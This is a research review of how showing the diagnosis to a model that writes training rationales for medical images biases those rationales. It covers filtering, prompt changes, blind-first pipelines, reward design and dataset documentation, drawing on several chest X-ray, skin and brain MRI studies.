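Even when the label is right, the reasoning may be wrong. The writer's 80% accuracy could mean that it recognizes the answer in 60% of the images and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. In that case, 200 of the 740 rationales that pass the filter (27%) come from guesses. Guesses succeed less often when the writer has to name a disease without a list of options, so the filter works better on open questions than on yes-or-no ones. It does nothing about ordinary misreading, which probably caused many of the invented lesions in the retinal rationales.

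Developers can lose fewer images by using a better blind writer. Ma and colleagues did something similar for text. They left a small language model unchanged and used examples with known answers to train a short sequence of numbers, which they placed before each question. This prefix raised the model's accuracy on science questions from 29.3% to 52.7%, although the model did not see the answers to those questions. They then used the model with its prefix as a teacher. The student wrote its own responses and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student that learned from four such teachers, one per subject, averaged 56.2%, compared with 21.2% for the untrained model.

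When Ma and colleagues instead gave the teacher each correct answer, the student improved only from 29.3% to 30.3% in science and from 7.2% to 9.3% in using software tools. The informed teacher mostly favored the same next tokens as the student, so the student had little to learn from it. These small gains therefore don't prove that hindsight did harm.

For images, the equivalent would be to train the writer on labeled scans and then have it write about different scans without their labels. The scans must be different because the writer may have memorized the labels of the scans it was trained on.

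### Changing the instruction or cutting a line

Lee and colleagues tested several repairs in mathematics. A student trained on hindsight-written rationales scored 16.2 points lower on competition problems than a student trained on answer-blind ones. The answer-blind student scored 95.1%. For the first repair, they kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction to the writer.

| Instruction to the writer, with the answer visible | Student's accuracy | Loss compared with answer-blind writing |
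|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive the result from scratch and give the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3% | 0.7 |

The instruction to derive first recovered nearly three quarters of the loss. The two neutral instructions, which did not ask the model to argue toward the answer, recovered almost all of it. In this experiment, most of the harm came from asking the model to justify the answer, and very little from letting the model see it. The last two losses may be slightly understated, because Lee and colleagues trained those students with a different memory-saving method. An answer-blind student trained that way scored 96.2% in a single run, about a point above the usual comparison.

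MedChain's instruction to explain why the box was correct resembles the first row. A developer could instead ask the writer to examine the images and answer the question, then supply the box only for a final check.

A neutral instruction may work less well on images. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the writer could solve every problem unaided, so it could ignore the answer and work through the problem itself. A vision-language model that can't find a lesion unaided can't do that, however neutral the instruction is.

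Lee and colleagues also tried repairing rationales after the model had written them. They took the 438 rationales that gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, which had produced the worst student, and deleted only the line where the answer first appeared. The typical cut was 302 characters, or about 1.4% of the text. The student's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, closing 83% of the gap to a student trained on answer-blind rationales for the same problems (94.0%). Two other training runs on the uncut text scored 66.0% and 71.8%, so the exact share is uncertain, but the improvement is much larger than the variation between runs.

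Such a small cut helps a surprising amount, given that the rest of the text still comes from a writer who knew the answer. This is probably because the early line teaches the student to guess first, while the calculations around it are mostly valid.

A developer can make the same cut in a medical rationale by deleting an opening such as "This is a melanoma". The filter that removed "ground truth" phrases from rare-disease rationales was similar and also raised accuracy. But neither repair removes findings that the writer invented to match the diagnosis.

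### Showing the answer only on the hard cases

Many developers would prefer STaR's compromise, in which the model gets the answer only after it fails. With Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues' student scored 4.0 points lower under this method than when trained on the unaided successes alone. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it scored 1.5 points lower.

These losses are smaller than if they were proportional to the share of hindsight-written rationales. That share was 45.8% for the first model and 27.6% for the second, which would have meant losses of 7.4 and 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student also learned something new from the rescued problems, which offset part of the harm.

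Zhang and colleagues found that rescued problems can do much more good than harm if the developer controls how the teacher uses the answer. In their HEAL experiments, the teacher tried each of 919 competition problems 30 times. It then made another 30 attempts, with the answer in view, at each problem it had solved less than half the time.

When the teacher had solved a problem at most once, they repaired its failed attempts. They measured the teacher's uncertainty about each next token and found where it rose most sharply in the first third of the text. They kept the text before that point, then showed the teacher the answer and asked it to continue. The teacher therefore wrote the opening of each repaired rationale while attempting the problem, before it had seen the answer.

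They then removed rationales that seemed to jump to the answer. For each step $s_t$ in a solution to problem $q$ with answer $a$, they calculated

$$R_t = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + 0.01}.$$

The numerator, perplexity, is high when a step is surprising given what came before it. The denominator is low when the teacher is almost sure of the answer after reading the step. A high ratio therefore marks a surprising step that suddenly makes the answer clear. For example, a step with a perplexity of 20 and an answer uncertainty of 0.1 gets a ratio of about 182, while a step with values of 3 and 1.5 gets about 2. They ignored the last two steps, where the answer is supposed to appear, and discarded the 20% of rationales with the highest peak ratios.

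About 39% of the final training set came from a teacher that had seen the answer. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on this set averaged 58.9% over five tests. A student trained only on the teacher's unaided successes averaged 51.1%, although the teacher had made as many attempts in total. Raising the number of unaided attempts from 30 to 128 per problem improved the average by only 1.4 points, so more unaided attempts would not easily have closed the gap.

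Without the filter for jumps, the student's score on the 2024 competition exam fell from 54.0% to 42.1%, a difference of between three and four problems on a 30-problem exam. Over all five tests, the unfiltered version averaged 54.2%, still ahead of blind sampling. Part of HEAL's advantage came from training in stages, starting with unaided successes and ending with repaired failures. But a staged method without hindsight averaged only 51.7%.

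The two sets of results are compatible. Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2% before Lee and colleagues trained it on its own rationales, so it had little to gain from extra problems and could easily pick up bad habits. Zhang and colleagues trained weaker student models on a stronger teacher's work, and these had much more to learn from problems that the teacher could not solve unaided. Small medical vision-language models that learn from large ones are closer to the second situation.

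HEAL's filter would need to change before anyone used it on images. A surprising step that settles the answer is suspicious in a proof, but a single X-ray finding can legitimately settle a diagnosis, as when a thin line along the edge of the lung reveals trapped air. The filter might discard a rationale based on such a finding. It might also keep an invented air bronchogram, because mentioning one right after consolidation is not surprising.

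Dukre and colleagues did not compare informed rationales (written knowing the answer) with blind ones (written without it) for the same scans, so the size of the harm on their images is unknown. For now, it is reasonable to mix the two, using blind rationales wherever enough attempts succeed and informed ones for the rest. The developer should label each rationale as blind or informed, so that anyone can later retrain without the informed ones and see what changes.

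### Recording the findings before the label

With images, the greatest danger is that the label changes the description. A developer can prevent this by having a model describe the image first, without the label, and then fixing the description so that nobody can alter it. A second model receives the description and the label and writes the conclusion. If $d$ is the description and $c$ the conclusion, the process is

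$$p(d, c \mid x, y) = p(d \mid x)\, p(c \mid d, y).$$

The label $y$ does not appear in the first factor, so it can affect which findings get emphasis in the conclusion but not which ones appear in the description.

Using two models doesn't keep the answer from shaping the rationale if both are given the answer. Dukre and colleagues describe their method as separating seeing from reasoning, but the model used for the seeing step already had the bounding box. The Fundus-R1 pipeline came closer to separating the two, because its describing model got a clue to the diagnosis only from the checklist. Using the same checklist for every image would remove that clue.

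*DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used fixed checklists for skin images. Gemini 2.5 Flash first described the visible structures, such as the lesion's border and symmetry. It then translated the description into standard terms, using a seven-point checklist for magnified images and a general list of skin features for ordinary photographs. Finally, it wrote a chain of reasoning from those terms to a diagnosis. The main text doesn't state whether the model already had the diagnosis when it wrote the description. If it did, this order would make the text easier to check but wouldn't make the description independent of the diagnosis.

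Even if the describing model never sees the label, a later filter can bias the dataset toward findings that match it. For example, the model might invent air bronchograms in 10% of a set of X-rays labeled "pneumonia". A checker then keeps every rationale that mentions them, because they support the label well, and rejects half of the others as unconvincing. Of every 100 rationales, 10 with invented bronchograms and 45 others remain, so the invented finding now appears in 18% of the set. A developer can avoid this by judging each description only against the image.

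Blind descriptions also miss real signs that a doctor would notice after hearing the diagnosis. A second look could recover some of these. The writer would finalize the first description, see the label, examine the image again and list any new findings separately. A student could then train on the first description alone or on both, and a specialist would know to check the added findings most carefully.

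### Tying each claim to its evidence

A rationale is easier to check if it gives the location of each finding in the image. A reviewer has to inspect the whole lesion to check "irregular border", but may need only a few seconds to check "irregular border, upper left edge". For a similar reason, the doctors who annotated brain scans for S-Chain drew boxes around the regions they described.

A writer with the label can draw a box around healthy lung and call it consolidation as easily as it can write the word, so a box does not prove that the finding is there. The developer could check the box by cropping the region and asking a separate model, which has neither the label nor the rationale, what the crop shows. This won't work for findings with no single location, such as overinflated lungs, or for statements that something is absent, such as "no fluid around the lungs."

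When the writer also has a caption or a hospital report, it can link each claim to a sentence in that source. This catches claims that have no source, but it can miss findings that are in the text and not visible in the image, as with OpenMedReason's captions. A developer should therefore mark each claim as coming from the image or from the text, and train the student to reproduce only the image-based claims if it will be given only the image.

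### Allowing the writer to reject the label

A writer that sees the answer could still offer some of the protection of a blind one if it objected to wrong labels. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) asked for such objections on text-only exam questions in English, Italian and Spanish. They gave Qwen3-32B the question, the options, relevant Wikipedia passages and the correct answer. They told it not to assume that the answer was correct, to reach its own conclusion, and to acknowledge any conflict between the two.

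They then discarded every rationale that ended on a different answer, so the student never trains on one that rejects the label. Permission to disagree can therefore affect only the tone of the rest. They also instructed the model to refine its response after identifying a conflict, which may have encouraged it to return to the given answer.

Ferrazzi and colleagues discarded fewer than 5% of the rationales, so the model rarely used its permission to disagree with the given answer. Without the answer, the same model got about 31% of the questions wrong on the English test set of one exam collection and 24% on the other. The comparison is rough, because those tests used different questions and didn't let the model reason in writing or consult Wikipedia. Still, the gap suggests that the model often accepted a given answer it wouldn't have chosen itself. Most of the given answers were presumably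 right, but the model might accept a wrong one just as readily.

The rationales did help student models. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6% after training on questions and answers alone and 54.3% after training with rationales. Adding the Wikipedia passages raised this to 56.7%. None of these comparisons included answer-blind rationales, so they leave the same question open as MedChain does.

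An objection is useful only if someone acts on it. The developer could keep the disputed rationale out of the training set until a specialist has reviewed the image and corrected or confirmed the label. In the earlier example, suppose that the writer objects to 5% of the 900 correct labels, which leaves 855. A single blind attempt leaves a set in which 2.7% of the labels are wrong. To match that, the writer must also object to about 76 of the 100 wrong labels. It would then keep 879 images, compared with the blind writer's 740, so a writer this accurate would be the better choice.

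Current writers may be far from that standard. When Ma and colleagues gave a small text model wrong answers, it went along with them about 60% of the time. At that rate, 60 of 915 images (6.6%) would still have wrong labels. The wrong-label test would give the figure for any other writer.

### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

With reinforcement learning in the last stage of training, the student model writes its own rationale without seeing the label, which the developer uses only to score the result. If the score depends only on the answer, the student isn't rewarded for describing the image accurately. Dukre and colleagues saw a related problem when they rewarded overlap with the correct box. Their smaller model became worse at recognizing a structure from a separate crop, but a larger version with nine billion parameters did not.

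Ru and colleagues directly tested rewards for findings. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on their skin rationales, then trained it further with different rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the outputs on 900 images against reference texts that dermatologists had revised line by line.

| Training | Free description | Checklist description | Free reasoning | Reasoning with a checklist |
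|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7 | 49.1 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| Reward for correct answer and format | 35.1 | 41.2 | 61.3 | 59.9 |
| The same, plus partial credit for related diagnoses | 39.7 | 48.1 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| The same, plus credit for correct findings | 43.9 | 59.3 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Dermatologists | 73.4 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 78.4 |

Rewarding only the answer and its format made the descriptions clearly worse than fine-tuning alone. Partial credit for a related diagnosis, such as another kind of skin cancer, improved the reasoning scores but left the descriptions slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. Only the reward for findings improved the descriptions. Its largest effect, 11.2 points, was on checklist descriptions, the format it scores. It hardly changed the reasoning scores, so a developer who measured only those would have missed most of the benefit.

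The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + S_{\text{diagnosis}} + g \cdot S_{\text{findings}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where $S_{\text{diagnosis}}$ measures how close the student's diagnosis is to the label in a family tree of skin diseases, and $S_{\text{findings}}$ measures how well its checklist matches the reference. The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with $S_{\text{diagnosis}}$. Ru and colleagues added it so that a student couldn't earn credit by filling in a standard checklist while getting the diagnosis wrong. Without it, the checklist score fell from 59.3 to 56.0.

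This factor makes the reward for evidence depend on the label. If the label is wrong, a student that describes the lesion accurately and names the true disease earns less for its description than one that gives the wrong label. A student also earns less for a perfect description of a harmless mole if it mistakes the mole for the melanoma it resembles. If a specialist marked an image's findings without knowing the diagnosis, a developer could drop the factor and reward the description on its own. But if the reference findings came from a model that knew the diagnosis, the reward would teach the student to repeat findings shaped by hindsight.

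## Are rationales recorded before the diagnosis is known better training data?

If a doctor finishes describing an image before learning the diagnosis, the diagnosis can't have influenced the description. Nobody has shown that such descriptions make better training data. A fair test would change only whether the writer knows the diagnosis, but the published comparisons also change who writes the rationale. Student models in these comparisons learn more from doctors' rationales than from model-written ones, but the results don't show whether it matters when the doctors learned the diagnosis.

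### What the chest X-ray readers knew

The chest X-ray collection by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to a large blind record. Readers dragged the cursor over each area as they discussed it. Software transcribed the speech and linked each passage to the marked points. The typical rationale has 117 words and 66 points.

Most readers could open the hospital report before they finished, but they evidently did not just copy it. When the report listed pneumonia, their rationales named it only 37.4% of the time, compared with 82.5% for fluid around the lungs.

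Information from outside the image may still have reached the text. About 84% of the rationales refer to change over time, for example by calling a finding stable. But the collection contains 45,272 examinations of 18,046 patients, so only about 60% of the examinations have an earlier one in the collection. Some of the extra references may be remarks that no earlier image was available. Others may come from the hospital report, which can include comparisons with an earlier X-ray that the reader never saw.

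The reports also contain the patient's clinical history. Readers cited it in 54.9% of the rationales for images with a history. Sharma and colleagues note that the stated reason for an X-ray often names or strongly implies the diagnosis. Rationales that cited the history matched the report on pneumothorax 16 points more often than those that did not. Overall, when one reader of an image cited the history and another did not, the one who cited it matched the report only 1.4 points more often on average.

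A rationale can reasonably draw on the patient's history and earlier images, since a doctor in a clinic has them too. But a student model that receives only the current X-ray may learn to write "unchanged since the last examination" without any basis for it.

### Doubt, disagreement and search

Readers hedged in 44.2% of rationales for good-quality images and in 84.1% for poor ones. Rationales written in hindsight could easily lose this pattern, because the label "pneumonia" is the same whether the X-ray is sharp or blurred. Sharma and colleagues had asked readers to explain their doubts, which probably increased hedging, but the request applied to every image, so it doesn't explain why readers hedged nearly twice as often on poor ones.

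Readers' hedging poorly predicted whether they agreed with the hospital report. Readers were confident but disagreed with the report in 23.0% of the rationales, and hedged but agreed in 22.7%. Since readers hedged in 60.6% of all rationales, confident ones must have matched the report about 42% of the time and hedged ones about 37%. Sharma and colleagues call this agreement "accuracy", but the report is one radiologist's opinion, and a confident reader who contradicts it may be right. Still, a student trained on these texts may learn when radiologists sound unsure but not when they are likely to be wrong.

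The collection also preserves disagreement between readers. On 300 test images, an average of 31.8% of readers disagreed about whether a given finding was present. A hindsight dataset replaces those opinions with one label, which every writer then justifies. A student can learn from several readers' separate rationales that the same image supports more than one interpretation.

Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict this disagreement from the image alone. Its average prediction was 36.0%, close to the true rate, but it was less accurate for particular findings. It predicted the least disagreement for pneumonia (26.6%), where readers disagreed 32.6% of the time. It predicted the most for normal images (39.2%), where readers disagreed least (26.4%).

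The cursor traces add a rough record of the search. Readers who covered the most zones, about 12 of 16 on average, matched the report in 78.2% of cases, compared with 68.3% for those who covered about six. A writer who starts from the label has little reason to mention the zones with no findings.

The traces also show that a rationale can give the answer early without hindsight. Readers marked a pneumothorax within their first four points in 45% of the rationales that mention one. They matched the report less often when they marked it that early (39.7%) than when they marked it later (72.4%).

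### One base model, different training texts

To test the rationales as training data, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on the same X-rays with the same settings, changing only the text. They tested the copies on 600 X-rays, half of them normal, from two other collections. Three radiologists also scored the models' reasoning for factuality on a five-point scale, where 5 means no invented findings.

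| Training text | Accuracy | Normal images | Images with disease | Factuality, NIH images | Factuality, MIMIC images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.3% | 76.3% | 4.3% | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| Rationales by GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.0% | 17.0% | 3.05 | 3.65 |
| Hospital reports | 50.5% | 49.3% | 51.7% | not scored | not scored |
| Readers' rationales | 52.3% | 55.7% | 49.0% | 4.69 | 4.36 |
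| Readers' rationales with cursor points | 62.7% | 71.0% | 54.3% | 4.50 | 4.63 |

The experiment can't measure what hindsight does, because none of the training texts in the table is clearly hindsight-written. GPT-5.2 apparently wrote its rationales for the same images without knowing the answers, since Sharma and colleagues mention no label or report among its inputs. The gap between 52.3% and 25.0% therefore compares human writing with model writing. Hospital reports are not hindsight-written in this sense either, since a radiologist writes them to reach a conclusion.

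If anything, the GPT-5.2 result suggests that writing rationales without seeing the label is risky when nothing filters them afterward. The usual answer-blind recipe removes rationales with wrong conclusions, but Sharma and colleagues do not mention doing this. Showing GPT-5.2 the label, or filtering its output, might have produced a better student model.

The size of the drop should also be treated with some caution. The original model called almost everything normal, so it scored 76.3% on normal images and almost nothing on the rest. Software extracted each model's diagnoses by searching for set patterns of words, so a student could lose points for unusual wording. The radiologists, who read the text, found a less consistent decline. The GPT-5.2 student scored below the original model for factuality on one collection and above it on the other. Both students trained on the readers' rationales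 scored well above the original model on both collections.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the readers' reasoning improves diagnosis compared with reports. The results for text alone give little support for this. The lead of 1.8 points is about 11 of the 600 images, and the 95% confidence intervals (48% to 56% and 46% to 55%) overlap almost completely. The student trained on rationales was ahead by 6.6 points on one collection and behind by 3.0 on the other. Adding the cursor points brought a much larger gain of 10.4 points. Recording where a reader looked may therefore matter more than recording a longer explanation.

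Before the training experiment, three other radiologists compared the readers' rationales with those of three models on 300 images, without knowing who wrote which. The readers averaged 4.88 for factuality and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.19, where 4 means one minor invented finding. The comparison favored the readers, who could consult the hospital report and correct their transcripts. A panel of 20 radiologists also reviewed the collection. On images with disease, the readers averaged 5.00, the maximum. This score is surprising because the readers often disagreed about what an image showed, unless all their disagreements came from missed findings rather than invented ones. Newer models may do better than those tested.

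### With part of the image missing

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the students relied on the image by blacking out the region that shows a disease and counting how often each model still reported the disease. The original model did so in 19.6% of cases, the student trained on readers' rationales in 6%, and the student that also had the cursor points in 4%. This suggests that training on the readers' text makes a model's diagnosis depend more on the right part of the image. But the test did not include the students trained on reports or on GPT-5.2's rationales, so it doesn't show whether those texts would have helped as much.

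When given no image, every model in the test reported disease every time. The students' training text always described a real X-ray, so they had no examples of how to respond without one. The students also did not reliably reproduce the readers' doubts. The original model identified low image resolution in 62% of cases. Training on the readers' rationales lowered this to 30%, and only the student with the cursor points reached 90%.

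### Doctors' rationales for brain scans

For one comparison in their brain MRI dataset, Le-Duc and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a brain slice and the answer, its dementia grade, as a "hint", then asked it to locate the diseased area, describe it and rate it. Student models trained on its rationales scored 4 to 5 points lower than those trained on the doctors' rationales.

It is less clear whether the doctors saw the dementia grades that came with the scans. Le-Duc and colleagues describe the annotation steps without mentioning that anyone hid the grades. If the doctors could see them, both sets of rationales were written in hindsight, and the difference again comes from the writer. If they could not, the experiment changed both the writer and whether the writer knew the grade.

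One of GPT-4.1's errors suggests that hindsight was not its only problem. It described a mass pressing on the left frontal part of a brain in which the doctors had found no shrinkage, only a widened fissure. Knowing the dementia grade would not explain this error, because a grade does not imply a mass. GPT-4.1 may have misread the scan, or it may have been misled by a question worded as if there were a diseased area to find.

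The 4-to-5-point difference is also uncertain because the 1,542 test slices come from only nine patients. Slices from one brain look alike, so errors on a single patient can lower a model's score by many points.

Training on the doctors' rationales raised the accuracy of three medical models by 8.9 to 13.5 points compared with training on grades alone. GPT-4.1's hindsight-written rationales therefore probably helped these models too, but less. In MedChain, hindsight-written rationales were also better than none.

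Much of the doctors' advantage did not depend on accurate locations. The model ExGra-Med scored 49.4% when trained on grades alone and 60.4% with the full rationales. When Le-Duc and colleagues replaced each training image's boxes with boxes from other images, it still scored 55.4%. With no boxes it scored 44.4%, so training with only the doctors' descriptions and ratings worked worse than training with no rationale.

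Le-Duc and colleagues also tested how much the final grade depends on the description. When they gave ExGra-Med the doctors' boxes and descriptions at test time, it graded correctly 99% of the time. The boxes alone had raised accuracy by only about two points. They conclude that an accurate description makes the diagnosis almost trivial.

Doctors diagnose dementia mainly from a patient's memory and daily functioning, with shrinkage on a scan as supporting evidence. Some people with shrunken brains have no dementia, so descriptions of single slices should sometimes point to the wrong grade. If the descriptions almost never do, the doctors may have written them with the grade in mind or used stock phrases for each grade. The grades could also have been based on the descriptions, since a few patients in the dataset have different grades on different slices. A record of what the doctors saw and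 when would help separate these possibilities.

The researchers kept an annotation only if at least two of the three doctors supported it, and they report 100% agreement among the remaining labels. This filter removes many individual mistakes, but also the images on which careful doctors differ. The chest X-ray collection keeps such images.

### Teaching cases with a known ending

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MedThinkVQA, a set of 8,067 cases from Eurorad, an online library of radiology teaching cases. Each case has a clinical history, several images, notes on each image, a summary of all the findings and a discussion. Radiologists submit the cases with the final diagnosis, so they presumably knew it when they wrote the notes, as doctors do when they write other case reports.

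When Yao and colleagues added the summaries to the images and history, the accuracy of four models rose by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points, with GPT-5 rising from roughly 46% to 88%. When the models wrote their own summaries first, their accuracy fell. Yao and colleagues infer that the models can reason from good evidence but have trouble extracting it from the images.

That is probably true, but a case author who knows the diagnosis also chooses which findings to include, and Ling's experiment showed how much selection in hindsight can help a model. Part of the gain from the Eurorad summaries may come from this selection. Comparing them with summaries by radiologists who had not seen the diagnosis would show how much. Experienced clinicians found some of the cases very difficult, which suggests that summaries written without the diagnosis would be less helpful than the originals.

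Yao and colleagues removed 137 cases in which the clinical history, which models receive as input, named the diagnosis or hinted at it, for example with "rule out" followed by the disease. They don't describe a similar check of the experts' summaries. A developer who wants to use the summaries as training rationales should check them in the same way.

Each question in the test set needed five answer options, so the researchers shortened longer lists of possible diagnoses. GPT-5-mini then edited the discussions to remove references to the deleted options. This keeps each discussion consistent with its question, but a reader can no longer see every alternative the radiologist considered.

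### What a dataset should document

Users of a dataset can't tell from a label such as "expert reasoning" whether the expert already knew the diagnosis. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), for example, describes a web interface for collecting radiologists' reasoning, "capturing their internal thought processes". That phrase could describe radiologists who are still deciding or who are explaining a known result, so users also need to know when the diagnosis became available.

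DeepSeek-R1 used finished radiology reports to write the seven-step rationales that *Step-CoT* describes as "expert-curated", and a physician then reviewed them. When a report did not contain the answer to a step, the model was instructed to try to infer it from the available evidence, which did not include the image. The rationales follow the order of a diagnosis, but the model could read the conclusion before writing the first step.

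| Rationales | Writer | What the writer knew | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Sharma and colleagues | Radiologists and trainees | Hospital report available after about two minutes; earlier reports in a series | Readers edited transcripts; a model translated some; a panel reviewed them |
| Brain scans, Le-Duc and colleagues | Three doctors | Unclear; each scan came with a dementia grade | Removal of annotations without consensus |
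| Comparison set for the same brain scans | GPT-4.1 | Correct grade | None described |
| Teaching cases, Yao and colleagues | Radiologists who submitted them | Presumably the final diagnosis | A model removed references to deleted options in the test set |
| Chest X-rays, *Step-CoT* | DeepSeek-R1 | Finished radiology report, but not the image | Review by one physician |

A dataset's documentation should answer these questions for each rationale:

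- What could the writer see besides the image, including the label, clinical history, earlier images and reports?
- When did each item become available, and did the writer open it before finishing?
- What did the instructions ask for, especially about doubt and alternative diagnoses?
- Who changed the text afterwards, what did they know, and what did the first version contain?
- Which rationales did the developers discard, and why?
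- What evidence supports the label, and how long before or after the image did it appear?

Software can collect most of this automatically. The chest X-ray platform already linked passages of speech to points on the image, so it could also have logged when a reader opened the report. A developer could then separate what each reader said before opening the report from what they added later. Without a log, a reader who never opened the report looks the same in the data as one who opened it halfway through the session.

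Hindsight can also affect a rationale when it is edited. The chest X-ray readers corrected their transcripts before submitting them, when most could already open the report. Many corrections would have fixed misheard words, but a reader could also have deleted a wrong first guess. Keeping both the original and edited transcripts would preserve those guesses, which are the part of a diagnosis that readers are most likely to remove once they know the answer.

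For older datasets, nobody may remember what the annotators saw. The documentation should then list their knowledge of the diagnosis as unknown, so that users don't assume the annotators worked without it.
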